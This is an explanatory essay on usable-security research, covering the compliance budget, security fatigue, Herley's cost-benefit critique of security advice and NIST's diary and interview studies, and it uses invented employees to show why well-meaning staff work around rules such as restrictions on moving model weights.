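# Compliance budget and security fatigue as explanations for workarounds of security rules

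## Why do well-meaning staff break security rules?

Organisations protect their information with rules on password length, file access and how data may leave the network. Well-meaning employees still break these rules, and since the late 1990s researchers in usable security, the study of how security measures fit the people who must work with them, have tried to explain why. Two of their explanations are the compliance budget, a limit on the effort people will accept for their organisation's security, and security fatigue, a weariness with security demands. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposed the first. Both build on an older observation about how a security rule looks to someone busy with other work.

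Jessica, for example, is a business analyst at a utility company who has to share a large set of confidential files with her team. She puts them on the company's document-sharing site and restricts access to the team, but the permissions are wrong and some colleagues cannot open anything. She submits an urgent request for a correction, but she knows from experience that it may take up to a week, and the team needs the files within two working days. Not everyone needs every file, but picking out the right ones for each person would take a long time, whereas attaching the whole archive to an email would take a minute.

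Jessica is a fictional character from a survey that Kirlappos (2016) used to check what employees had said in interviews. The survey is described in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, a doctoral thesis at University College London. Real delays can be much longer. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) quote an employee whose new teammate used other people's logins while he waited about four months for access to the systems he needed. By then he was about to leave.

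### Four ways to break a rule

If Jessica sends the email, it will be a workaround, a way of getting a job done that breaks or sidesteps a security rule without intent to harm the organisation. She knows that the files are confidential and that the company restricts them, and she wants the job done on time. A monitoring system may record much the same event for an employee who is selling the archive to a competitor, but that employee is acting maliciously, meaning to harm the organisation or to profit at its expense. A workaround also differs from a mistake, in which the person intends to follow the rule and slips. Kirlappos gives the example of Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which accidentally sent information about a closed investigation to outsiders. Other people break a rule because they have never heard of it or do not see that it applies to them.

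Writers on security often separate insiders only by whether they mean harm. Liu, Wang and Camp, in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, contrast the malicious insider with the "inadvertent insider", who means no harm but does not manage security responsibly. That second category is wide enough to include both Jessica and someone who mistypes an address, and the two need different remedies. Training can help a person who does not know the rule, and a confirmation prompt may catch the wrong address, but neither would help Jessica get the files to her colleagues in two days.

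These reasons can overlap, however. For *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) interviewed employees of a large energy company, some of whom carried sensitive files on unencrypted memory sticks because the encrypted ones were slower to use. They knew that this broke the policy. Some wiped the sticks afterwards as a precaution, without realising that others can easily recover deleted data, so their workaround rested partly on ignorance of the risk. In other cases from the interviews, employees had no secure option because the company's encrypted sticks were too small for the files or the network drive was full.

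### Primary tasks, secondary tasks and friction

An employee's primary task is the work they are trying to do and are rewarded for. A secondary task is a step they must finish before continuing that work, such as logging in or requesting approval. In *Transforming the "Weakest Link"*, Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001) called such steps "enabling tasks" and argued that people will look for ways to skip the ones that have no obvious benefit to them.

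Security is a secondary task for nearly all staff, since hardly anyone sits down at a computer to authenticate. It is the primary task only for the security department, which partly explains why the person who writes a rule and the person who has to follow it can judge it so differently. Sasse and colleagues compare security with safety. Both protect people and organisations over the long term but compete in the short term with the work at hand, which tends to take priority.

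Friction is the time, effort, delay and interruption that a security rule adds to the primary task. How much it matters depends on the work as well as the rule. Kirlappos cites an earlier finding by Brostoff and Sasse that users would not spend one minute logging in to a system they meant to use only briefly; the same minute would presumably matter less before a full day's work. A fifteen-minute password reset is tolerable on a quiet afternoon, but Sasse and colleagues point out that it is useless when an important customer wants a quote immediately. In Jessica's case, the request takes little effort, and nearly all the friction is the wait.

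Of the 118 employees in the 2014 interviews, 47 described situations in which the prescribed procedure slowed their work, and 53 described security mechanisms that blocked it. The interviews were fairly open, so these figures include only the employees who happened to mention such problems. They show that the problems were common in that company, but not exactly how common.

### Who pays and who benefits

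Employees bear the burden of following a security rule, while the organisation gets most of the benefit. If Jessica waits for the permissions, she misses her deadline and has to explain why. If she sends the email and a file leaks, the company suffers most of the loss, possibly months later, and nobody may trace it to her. Employees surveyed about her dilemma most often chose the email. In their comments, most described the harm from the missed deadline as certain and severe, and the security risk as only a possibility.

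Employers reinforce this choice. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that organisations set high targets for both productivity and security, leave employees to settle the conflicts, and then reward productivity. They also seldom carry out the punishments they threaten. One of the researchers had worked on an unpublished study of a company that publicly declared that breaking any of its main security rules was grounds for instant dismissal. Enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month. Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, quotes Cormac Herley, a researcher who applied economic reasoning to security advice, on the underlying problem: security people "value users' time at zero". If a new rule takes an hour from each of a thousand employees, that time doesn't appear in the security budget, so the rule looks free to the department that issues it.

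Employees share some of the benefits of security, since they have some stake in their employer's survival and reputation, and many also see careful handling of information as part of doing their job properly. All 118 people in the 2014 interviews understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. The interviewees were volunteers who answered a notice in a company newsletter, with the encouragement of the chief information security officer and a payment of about $40. The figures therefore need some discounting, because people who care about security were probably over-represented and the interviewees were describing their own conduct. But many of them also admitted to workarounds, and indifference to security does not explain that combination well.

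### What Adams and Sasse found in 1999

For a long time, the standard explanation was that staff didn't care about security. When Anne Adams and Angela Sasse began to study passwords at work, according to their 1999 paper *Users Are Not the Enemy*, the general consensus was that most users were careless and unmotivated. Security departments regarded users as "inherently insecure" and told them as little as possible. They were following the military's need-to-know principle, which holds that a security mechanism becomes easier to attack with each additional person who understands it. They expected drills and threats of punishment to produce the right behaviour. A US federal standard recommended that passwords draw on a large set of characters, change frequently and belong to one individual each. Researchers worked on making passwords harder to crack and rarely asked whether people could use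 them.

According to Sasse's later account, the rising cost of resetting passwords at the telecommunications company BT prompted Adams and Sasse's study. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then held 30 in-depth interviews at the technology company and a construction firm. They analysed the responses and interviews using grounded theory, a method in which researchers derive categories from what participants say instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

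"Users Are Not the Enemy" (Adams and Sasse, 1999) describes a password rule that defeated its own purpose. The company makes staff change their passwords every month on several systems, so people use a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3. Similar passwords are easy to confuse in memory, so people forget which one is current and write it down. Having broken one rule, they take the others less seriously. One employee reasoned that since everyone knew about the note in his drawer, he might as well stick it on the screen. The security department sees the note, concludes that users are careless and brings in stricter rules, which take more effort to follow.

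Half the respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share could have been much higher than 50%. The sample was also not random, so the figure is best read as a sign that the habit was common.

At both the technology company and the construction firm, staff complained that password rules did not match the way they worked. The technology company required individual passwords for group work, which staff thought senseless, and they wanted shared ones. The construction firm prescribed group passwords even for personal material such as email, and its staff emphatically rejected sharing. Simple laziness does not fit this evidence. The best evidence of motivation also came from the construction firm, where security was weak, the threats were plain to see, and employees took exemplary care of their own passwords.

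Ignorance also played a large part, though later summaries of the study can overstate the role of friction. Users had no training in choosing passwords and little idea how attackers cracked them. One thought a stranger was unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. Adams and Sasse blamed the need-to-know principle, since departments that withheld information from users could hardly expect good judgement from them. They wanted security staff to explain the threats, find out how people worked and design around that.

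People had called for usable security before Adams and Sasse. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should be easy to use and should not burden its users with a long list of rules, and Mary Ellen Zurko and Richard Simon introduced the term "user-centred security" in 1996. Adams and Sasse contributed evidence from ordinary workplaces. Security departments had asked what was wrong with the users, and this evidence made it possible to ask instead what a rule required of users and whether they could do it.

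Their causal claim relied heavily on what users said about themselves, and someone who has broken a rule has an obvious reason to blame the rule. Helpdesk records are less open to that objection. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich examined six months of password-reset logs at BT and found that normal users accounted for 91.7% of resets. Security staff had attributed the growing number of resets to a few "repeat offenders" who needed six or more a month. The percentage counts resets, not people, so it does not support Sasse and colleagues' conclusion that more than 90% of users could not cope with the password system. It does show that a careless few were not causing most of the resets. In a separate questionnaire, 144 BT employees reported having an average of 16 passwords each, which suggests a more likely cause.

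The older view, that staff break security rules out of ignorance or wilful disobedience, has persisted. Kirlappos and colleagues wrote in 2014 that security experts still held it. Parkin (2025), in *When User Needs Meet Power*, notes that password complexity rules took decades to lose official favour despite the early research against them, and that workplaces still rely heavily on one-size-fits-all training to teach the subject.

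### Why this matters for model weights

None of these studies looked at artificial intelligence laboratories, where the file that a colleague cannot open may hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing weights takes an enormous amount of computing, but they are easy to copy. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights occupies about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the laboratory cannot get the copy back. Laboratories therefore restrict the movement of weights out of protected systems. An outside thief has to defeat those protections, but many researchers already have legitimate access because running, testing and modifying models is their primary task. If an experiment is waiting and the approved route takes days, a researcher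 may put a second copy on a less protected machine. She means no more harm than Jessica does, but she has made the weights easier to steal.

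## What is the compliance budget, and how does it get spent?

The compliance budget is the total effort and inconvenience that a person will accept for the sake of an organisation's security. Beautement and colleagues based the idea on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not comply with security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the actual or expected burden of complying against the benefits to themselves and the organisation. Employees accept this burden up to a compliance threshold, beyond which they are likely to ignore or avoid further rules.

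The compliance budget goes further than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison because all security rules draw on the same budget. An employee might willingly encrypt a file if that were her only security task that day, yet refuse after two password changes and a locked laptop. A security department that assesses its rules one at a time will miss this cumulative effect, since each rule can look reasonable by itself.

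Seventeen interviews are enough to collect the reasons people give, but too few to show how common each reason is. The interviewers asked about past decisions, so they could not observe compliance declining as demands accumulated. The study is therefore better evidence for the list of costs and benefits than for a threshold at which tolerance runs out, which later experiments would need to test.

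### What compliance costs an employee

The interviews covered everyday security tasks such as using passwords, encrypting data and installing software patches. In her slides on the study, Sasse divides the cost of such tasks into effort, interference with the primary task and risk.

Effort can be physical, such as typing a password or fetching a security token from another room, or mental, such as remembering which password belongs to which system or deciding whether a document counts as confidential. Sasse gives the example of users who spend 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Over 20 working days, the logins take ten hours, five times as long as the updates, although the updates are probably what people would complain about. Some users also had to create four passwords a year for systems they opened only once or twice a year, so they created passwords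 more often than they used the systems.

Disruption to the primary task can take up far more time and effort than the security step itself. Sasse lists delay, failure and restarting separately. Delay is time spent waiting, for example for an administrator to approve a request. Failure means the step goes wrong. If someone mistypes a password three times and the system locks the account, a ten-second login becomes a call to the helpdesk. Restarting is the work of getting back to where one was. If a screen locks while an analyst is reading a printed report, she has to log in again, reopen the spreadsheet and recover her train of thought. The security department's figures would include only the login.

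Employees also consider the risk to themselves. They may miss a deadline if they follow a rule or be punished if they break it, and they judge how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. As in Jessica's case, the missed deadline usually seems more likely.

The benefits of compliance are fewer than the costs. An employee who complies avoids punishment and helps protect the organisation from financial loss and damage to its reputation. Beautement and colleagues list the perceived costs and benefits to the organisation among the main factors in the decision whether to comply, but the organisation's interests do not all favour compliance. A salesman who skips a security step to get a quote to a customer on time can honestly believe he is putting the company first.

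All of these are costs and benefits as the employee sees them, and according to Sasse the perceived cost to the user matters more than the measurable cost. A 20-second login feels longer to someone who has a customer on the telephone or has already logged in nine times since breakfast, so a security department that only times the login can underestimate how much employees will object to it. *Human factors* (Grossman, 2009), a column about the study, gives the example of logging on to six machines with six different passwords. This is annoying but probably tolerable twice a day, and unbearable if every machine logs the user out after two minutes without a keystroke. The column also compares how the same airport checkpoint procedure feels to a rested passenger travelling alone through an empty airport and to a single parent who arrives after an overnight flight, with three tired children and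 an hour's queue ahead.

This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. If perceived cost means whatever leads a person to stop complying, the theory can explain any behaviour after the fact. A proper test needs a measure of perceived cost that does not depend on whether the person complied. Sasse's group was working on one in the laboratory, using a modified version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. They wanted to measure how demanding and disruptive a security mechanism seemed to the people using it.

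### How the load adds up

The claim that perceived load accumulates from task to task can be written as an inequality. The version here is a reconstruction and does not come from Beautement and colleagues. A person complies with the next demand when

B + (p × S) > C × w(L)

Here B is the benefit the person sees in complying. p is the chance that someone will notice a violation, and S is how bad the punishment would be, so p × S is the expected sanction. C is the perceived cost of this demand, and L is the load of security demands the person has already borne. The weight w(L) equals 1 when L is zero and rises as L grows.

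Most of these terms are standard. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) applies rational choice theory, which assumes that people tend to make logical decisions, and describes an employee's attitude as depending on the benefit of compliance, the cost of compliance and the cost of non-compliance. The compliance budget adds the weight w(L). If w(L) always equalled 1, earlier demands would not affect later decisions, and there would be no budget.

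The weight could stay at 1 until the load reached a fixed limit, then jump so high that no further rule passed the test, like a bank account running out of money. Or it could climb gradually, so that people dropped the rules they thought least worthwhile first and kept to the most important ones much longer. Each rule would then have its own threshold. The gradual version seems more plausible, since an employee who has stopped encrypting attachments by four o'clock will probably still refuse to give her password to a stranger.

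The inequality summarises a judgement that employees might reach by instinct, without doing the arithmetic. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, describes the employee as a decision-maker with limited time and information who quickly judges drawbacks and benefits.

Daniel, an invented employee, handles claims at an insurance company. To email a customer's file to an outside assessor, he must put it in an encrypted archive and phone the assessor with the password. The perceived cost is 4 units. He values the protection this gives the customer and the company at 5. He thinks there is a 10% chance that someone would notice an unencrypted file, and he would rate the resulting reprimand at 10, so the expected sanction is 1. The left side of the inequality is therefore 5 + 1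 = 6. In this example, the weight is 1 + L/20 and his load returns to zero overnight.

| Time | Security demand | Perceived cost | Load already borne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:45 | Log in to the laptop and the network | 2 | 0 |
| 09:30 | Encrypt a customer's file | 4 | 2 |
| 11:00 | Replace an expired password | 5 | 6 |
| 13:30 | Log in again after several screen locks | 3 | 11 |
| 15:00 | Fill in a rejected access request again | 4 | 14 |
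| 16:30 | Encrypt another customer's file | 4 | 18 |

At 09:30 the weighted cost of encryption is 4 × 1.1, or 4.4. This is less than 6, so Daniel encrypts the file. At 16:30 it is 4 × 1.9, or 7.6, so he sends the file unencrypted. The rule, the risk and his opinion of both have not changed. His break-even point is a load of 10, which he passed at 11:00 when the system made him replace a password unrelated to customers' files.

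Daniel could not have refused most of the other demands. He cannot open his laptop without a password, but he can email a file without encrypting it. If the theory is right, meeting the demands that a system enforces uses up the tolerance people need to meet the voluntary ones. An organisation could then see perfect compliance with its password rule and never connect that rule with the unencrypted files its staff send in the afternoon.

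A simpler explanation for the same day is that the assessor may have wanted the second file by five o'clock. The delay would then have mattered more in the afternoon, so C itself would have risen from 4 to 7 or 8, and Daniel would have skipped the encryption even if w(L) had been 1 all day. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to keep the deadline the same and vary only the number of earlier demands. Asking employees why they broke a rule when they were busy cannot separate them, because busy days tend to bring both more deadlines and more logins.

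### What managers can change

To help security managers influence these decisions, Beautement and colleagues identified five factors that managers can affect: the design of the security mechanism, the organisation's security culture, employees' awareness of the risks, monitoring, and sanctions. Each corresponds to a term in the inequality.

Better design lowers C. If a new tool handled the password automatically and cut the cost of encryption from 4 units to 3, the morning's encryption would also have added less to Daniel's load, which would be 17 at 16:30 instead of 18. The weighted cost of encrypting the second file would then be 3 × 1.85, or 5.55, and he would encrypt it too. Awareness and culture raise B. An employee who understands how a leaked claim file could harm a customer has more reason to protect it, and so does one whose colleagues would be shocked to see it sent unencrypted.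 Without the new tool, Daniel's B would have to rise by about a third, from 5 to more than 6.6, to change his decision in the afternoon.

Monitoring raises p and sanctions raise S. Because the two multiply, neither is much use without the other. With the reprimand still at 10, the chance of detection would have to rise from 10% to more than 26%. If employees believe that managers never carry out their threats, S is close to zero and better monitoring will achieve almost nothing. The company that would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month had this problem. Monitoring can also add to the load. A form on which staff must justify each file they send makes violations easier to detect, but it is one more demand on them.

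Managers can also improve compliance with one rule by removing other demands. If Daniel had not had to replace the password or repeat the access request, his load at 16:30 would have been 9 instead of 18. The weighted cost of encryption would have been 5.8, and he would have complied without training, threats or a change to the encryption rule. This remedy is specific to the compliance budget, since an ordinary cost-benefit account gives no reason to expect that abolishing one rule will improve compliance with another.

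Beautement and colleagues argue that organisations should manage the compliance budget like a financial one, because compliance can limit how effective their security measures are. By that reasoning, an organisation should find out which rules prevent the most harm, keep those, and drop or automate the rest. An additional rule with a small benefit may still lower security overall if people follow it instead of a better one.

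A manager can influence both where the threshold seems to lie and how quickly employees approach it. According to Beautement and colleagues, this requires understanding how employees decide and what feedback they get afterwards. Feedback usually favours the workaround. When Daniel sends a file unencrypted, he saves several minutes and sees nothing bad happen. Even if the rule had protected a customer every time he followed it, he would not have seen that. Unless someone tells him about the attacks the rule has stopped, he will gradually conclude from experience that it is unnecessary.

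A compliance budget can't be tracked like a financial one, where the remaining money and the date of the next allocation are known. Nobody can look up how much tolerance Daniel has left, or say with confidence whether it recovers overnight, over a weekend or only when he changes jobs. Employees also differ, so a set of rules that leaves one person well below the threshold may push a colleague over it. A manager can still follow the general advice to remove useless rules, since this saves time whether or not there is a limit, but probably can't calculate how many rules a workforce will tolerate.

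### Herley's case for rejecting security advice

A company can add up the demands it makes on its staff. As Grossman observed, nobody does this for the public, because none of the companies a person deals with sees any advantage in cooperating with the others. A customer worn out by her bank's procedures cannot ask her broker for easier ones on that account. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, considered such customers in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) and argued that users who ignore security advice are usually making a sound economic decision.

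His title refers to externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people other than those who carry it out. Herley gives the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and produced $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds of someone's time, the recipients lost 1,944 hours in total. At twice the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that time was worth about $28,000, roughly ten times the campaign's sales. Herley argues that security advice works similarly, because it imposes small costs on many people but not on those who issue it.

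He proposed a test for any piece of advice. Suppose that an attack harms a fraction p of users each year (p here is the share of victims, not Daniel's chance of detection), and that each victim suffers harm H. Advice that reduces the fraction by Δp is worth Δp × H a year to the average user. It is worth following only if

ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the extra effort that the advice demands of each user in a year. Security experts, in Herley's view, usually ask only whether the advice reduces the risk at all. Almost any advice does, so almost any advice seems worth giving.

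Herley applied this test to phishing, in which criminals imitate the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords. Experts advised users to check web addresses for signs of forgery. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and he assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences. The average user lost 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times as much time as it would save even if it stopped every attack.

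Herley then valued the time at twice the minimum wage, which made an hour from each of the 180 million American adults online worth about $2.6 billion. At that rate, a minute a day from each of them cost $15.9 billion a year. The time victims spent clearing up was worth $96 million a year, and he and a colleague had estimated direct losses to phishing at $60 million a year. Together, these losses were about a hundredth of the cost of the precaution.

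The minute a day is an assumption, and an experienced user might need much less. But the conclusion would hold even at one second a day, because checking addresses would then take about six minutes a year, more than the 2.22 minutes it could save. By Herley's figures, advice that eliminated phishing altogether would break even at 0.36 seconds a day. Advice that halved the risk would have to take less than 0.2 seconds.

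The user's own benefit may be smaller still, because banks generally refunded stolen money. US regulations limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days of discovering it, even if the customer had written the PIN on the card. Some advice also does nothing against the attacks people face. A long, complicated password gives no protection if the user types it into a forged website or if malicious software records the keystrokes. Using a different password for each account does have some benefit, but the typical user, according to Herley, had 25 accounts and about 6.5 passwords, so following that advice would have nearly quadrupled the number to remember.

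Herley's argument depends on the compliance budget as well as on the merits of each rule. At the time, the US government's computer emergency team was publishing 51 security tips for the public, each leading to at least a page of text. Herley described users' effort budget as in effect exhausted, so they could accept new advice only by abandoning some they already followed. He compared those who issue advice to villagers overgrazing a common pasture. Each addition seems harmless to the person who makes it, but together they require more effort than anyone can give. He wrote that, in the terms of Beautement and colleagues, users were in an impossible position with respect to compliance.

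The figures describe the internet of 2009, and Herley complained that people knew little about how often attacks really happened. The 0.37% rate also came from a population in which some people were already careful. If everybody had stopped checking, phishing would have become more profitable and criminals would presumably have done more of it, so the observed rate understates what the advice prevents. Averages also hide differences between people. Advice that wastes most users' time may be well worth following for people whom criminals are likely to target.

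Herley wanted experts to estimate how many people each attack harms, direct advice at those most at risk, withdraw obsolete advice, and rank the rest so that users with limited patience knew where to begin. He accepted that strong passwords are better than weak ones, and he did not conclude that security advice was useless or that people should ignore it. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) built on his work and on the compliance budget with a formal method for identifying the costs and benefits of every class of authentication advice.

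### When the employer bears the loss

Herley's calculation works for the public because the people who make the effort are, on average, the same people who would suffer the harm. At work, employees make the effort, but the employer's loss from a breach may be thousands of times greater than that of the employee who caused it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and a rule takes each of them one minute on each of 220 working days. The rule uses about 3,700 hours a year, which at $50 an hour costs the company roughly $183,000. If it reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million breach from 2% to 1%, it prevents an average loss of $500,000 a year, so by Herley's own test the company should keep it. But each employee has a reason to skip the rule, because following it takes nearly four hours a year and brings them little beyond a slightly more secure employer.

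Herley's argument applies only partly to the workplace. It helps explain why employees reject rules, but it does not show that their employer benefits when they do. Herley calls a response "rational" when it makes sense given the burdens and benefits to the person responding. An employer who wants employees to respond differently has to make the rule easier to follow or give them a larger share of its benefits.

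Employers can abuse this reply, though, because a security department can justify nearly any rule by imagining a terrible enough breach. Herley warned against treating the worst case as the expected one. The calculation depends just as much on how far the rule reduces the risk. If the rule in the example lowered the chance of a breach by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, it would save $50,000 a year and cost $183,000, so employees who ignored it would save the company money. For model weights, the possible loss is very large and the reduction in risk from any single rule is hard to estimate, which makes it easy to defend too many rules.

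### Modelling the use of memory sticks

*Modelling the Human and Technological Costs and Benefits of USB Memory Stick Security* was an early attempt to quantify such a trade-off for data transfer. Beautement, Coles and colleagues presented it at a workshop on the economics of information security in 2008 and published it as a book chapter in 2009. Its eight authors included all three who had proposed the compliance budget.

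Employees can use a memory stick to carry files to a customer or work on them at home, but they can also leave it on a train. Security specialists call these two concerns availability (people can get information when they need it) and confidentiality (nobody else can get it). Encryption improves confidentiality but may reduce availability if a customer cannot open the stick or an employee forgets the password.

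The authors borrowed their approach from models of how central banks set interest rates. A central bank that raises its rate tends to reduce inflation but also to slow the economy, so it cannot pursue either goal without regard to the other. Economists commonly represent its problem as keeping the following quantity as small as possible:

a × (inflation − target)² + b × (output − target)²

The weights a and b show how much the bank cares about each goal. Because the gaps are squared, one large miss counts for more than two small ones. In the security model, the competing goals are confidentiality and availability, and the organisation chooses how much to invest against threats to each.

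To use such a model, an organisation must know how its choices affect what people do. The authors therefore built a process model, which represents an activity as a series of steps, from data about how employees of a financial services company used memory sticks. The steps might include copying a file, deciding whether to encrypt it, travelling with the stick, and losing it or handing it to a customer. They aimed to investigate how a model of this kind could be formulated, so the work demonstrates a method. Its main contribution here is to include staff behaviour in the same calculation as the technology.

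Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose the company scores confidentiality and availability out of 100, aims for 100 on both and gives them equal weight. With optional encryption, it scores 70 for confidentiality and 95 for availability. The shortfalls are 30 and 5, and their squares add up to 925. Compulsory encryption would raise confidentiality to 90 and reduce availability to 75, for a total of 725. Since a lower total is better, the company should make encryption compulsory. If it gave availability twice the weight of confidentiality, the totals would be 950 for optional encryption and 1,350 for compulsory encryption, so it should leave encryption optional.

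Both calculations assume that staff obey. If many of them instead find the encrypted sticks too troublesome and email the files to their personal accounts, availability recovers to 85 because people can get at their files again, but confidentiality falls to 65, lower than when encryption was optional. The total under equal weights is then 1,450, which makes compulsory encryption the worse policy, though an analyst who left workarounds out of the model would have recommended it.

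## What is security fatigue, and what did NIST find?

According to the compliance budget, Daniel sends his second file unencrypted because encrypting it now seems more trouble than it is worth. He might also do it because he is sick of security and no longer thinks about it. Security fatigue is this weariness with security demands, or reluctance to deal with them. Furnell and Thomson (2009) used the term in *Recognising and addressing 'security fatigue'*, where they observed that security can fail even when awareness, skill and investment are all in place. The term became widely known in 2016 through a study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes security guidance for the rest of the government.

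### Forty interviews with the public

Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos, Sandra Spickard Prettyman and Susanne Furman published the study, *Security Fatigue*, in the magazine *IT Professional*. It drew on interviews with 40 people from the Washington area and central Pennsylvania, held more than five years earlier, between January and March 2011, according to McNeil (2016) in *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*. The participants were in their 20s to 60s and held a variety of jobs.

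The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewers asked everyone the same open questions and followed up on the answers. They asked what people did online at work and at home, how they thought about computer security, and whether they knew its icons, tools and terms, but they did not ask about fatigue.

Participants brought up security fatigue without being asked about it. The researchers noticed signs of weariness during their analysis, so they went back through the interviews and marked the passages that expressed it. The Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* (2016) reports that they found it in 25 of the 40 interviews. Richardson's *Cyber Security Tip for CISOs* (2016) reports that the comments filled eight single-spaced pages.

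The researchers identified five characteristics of fatigue: resignation, a sense of having lost control, fatalism, playing down risks, and avoiding decisions. One participant had stopped paying attention to virus warnings because people "get weary of being bombarded". Another said that anyone who wanted to steal an email about blueberry muffins was welcome to it. Some left security to their bank, employer or online shop. Others asked what they could do if large companies and the government could not keep attackers out.

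Only the first of these comments clearly describes fatigue. Someone without security fatigue could also believe, perhaps correctly, that nobody wants to read about muffins. The researchers defined the category after seeing the data, and made it broad enough to include this kind of indifference. A narrower definition would probably have produced a figure lower than 25.

The researchers explained the weariness through decision fatigue, the idea that each decision a person makes in a day makes the next one harder. Theofanos said that people who are tired of deciding either avoid the decision or fall back on habit. *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*, NIST's announcement of the study, says that too many security decisions lead to decision fatigue and then to security fatigue, after which people choose the easiest option, act on impulse or ignore security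 rules. For example, someone who has to invent a new password at the end of a long day might reuse an old one.

Decision fatigue is a plausible explanation for what participants said, but the interviews did not test it. Nobody counted how many decisions each participant made or checked whether those who made more were more tired. Decision fatigue is also closely related to ego depletion, the disputed theory that using self-control depletes a limited resource.

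Stanton and colleagues recommended limiting the number of security decisions people have to make, making the right action simple to choose, and designing systems so that people can decide consistently. For instance, if employees can log in with a password or an identity card, and the card is easier and more secure, the system should offer the card first.

The third recommendation, consistency, lets people act from habit, which is less tiring than thinking about each case. But Parkin, Krol and colleagues (2016) point out in *Applying Cognitive Control Modes to Identify Security Fatigue Hotspots* that people following a routine can miss cues that call for a different response. An employee who approves the same login prompt every morning may approve it just as readily when an attacker has triggered it.

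### From the public to the workplace

CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber 'security fatigue'* notes that the 40 participants do not represent the US population and that the researchers analysed their language rather than testing it statistically. Security fatigue appeared in 25 of the 40 interviews, but this does not show that 63% of Americans suffer from it.

The study offers even less evidence about employees who break security rules. A shopper tired of passwords can abandon the purchase or choose a weak password without anyone monitoring or disciplining her, whereas an employee usually has to finish the task and may face both a deadline and a reprimand. Although the interviews covered computer use at work, the participants were not colleagues under one set of rules, so the researchers could not tell which rules tired people or how many were too many. The researchers also had only the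 participants' own accounts of what they did when tired.

NIST planned further interviews with people who had different levels of responsibility for security. A follow-up study, *Be Prepared* (Theofanos, Stanton and colleagues, 2017), compared 21 members of the public with 23 experts from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. The experts helped write the security guidance for the whole federal government.

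The researchers summarised each group's outlook as a chain of causes. Members of the public know little about the threats, so they trust websites too much and make no plans. Every incident then forces new decisions on them, which leads to security fatigue. The experts know the threats, trust nothing online and plan for trouble, so they are not afraid. Several found security exciting. When they were frustrated, it was mostly with people who did not take it seriously.

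The experts presumably took more precautions than the other group without being more fatigued, so fatigue probably depends on more than the number of precautions. Knowledge and a sense of control may protect people from it. However, security was these experts' primary task, and the interviewers asked about their experience of the internet, not about obeying an employer's rules. Little can therefore be inferred about skilled people for whom security is a secondary task. NIST had also supported an earlier study of such people.

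### A day of log-ins

In *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014), NIST employees recorded every time they had to prove their identity during one 24-hour period. Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) presented the main findings at a conference in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*. Angela Sasse, who had helped propose the compliance budget, worked on both papers.

Twenty-five employees volunteered, 23 supplied usable diaries, and 22 of those gave interviews within a month. Sixteen of the 23 were researchers, 13 of them with a background in computer science. The others were technical supervisors, system administrators and administrative staff. For each event, participants noted the time, place, device and purpose, any problem, and how frustrated they felt on a scale from 1 to 5.

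They recorded 528 events, an average of 23 each, ranging from 4 to 40. Most were log-ins to computers and software, although 49 involved showing or scanning a badge at a gate or door. Problems occurred in 48 events, or 9.1%. Half of these were mistyped passwords, and people usually tried again. The researchers also scored how much each event disrupted the person's work, using weights they had chosen themselves, and rated 88% as mildly disruptive.

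Frustration depended on more than whether something went wrong. One participant reported a single problem in 24 events and an average frustration of 4.67, while another had at least eight problems and averaged 1.53. Frustration seemed to rise with the number of items a person had to supply, such as a username, a password and a code. It averaged 1.58 for events that required one item and 2.36 for those that required four. These ratings are rough, because the form labelled the middle of the scale "neutral" and some participants left it blank.

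In the interviews, ten participants complained about computers that locked after 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement, sometimes while the user was sitting at the computer. Others disliked passwords that expired more often than they were used. One participant considered setting a reminder to renew the travel system password every two months, but decided against it because a year without travel would have meant six password changes to avoid one delay of five to 15 minutes.

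### Perceived load and actual load

At the briefings, several participants said they would need more diary forms because they logged in so often. Afterwards, many were surprised by how few log-ins they had recorded. A few had underestimated the number, but far more had overestimated it.

Steves and colleagues attribute the gap to an "emotional load" left by earlier bad experiences. One participant had spent about three hours working out which old password a faulty restore had put back on a device, while a major part of the network was down. They argue that after a few such incidents, even an ordinary log-in can seem to take more time and effort than it does. They add that people remember interruptions well, particularly those imposed by someone else.

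Part of the gap may have come from incomplete diaries. Seven of the 20 people who recorded events on the NIST campus left out the guard at the gate, and they may have forgotten other events too. Keeping a diary also led some people to lock their computers more often than usual, but that would have increased the number of log-ins, so it cannot explain why the number was lower than they expected.

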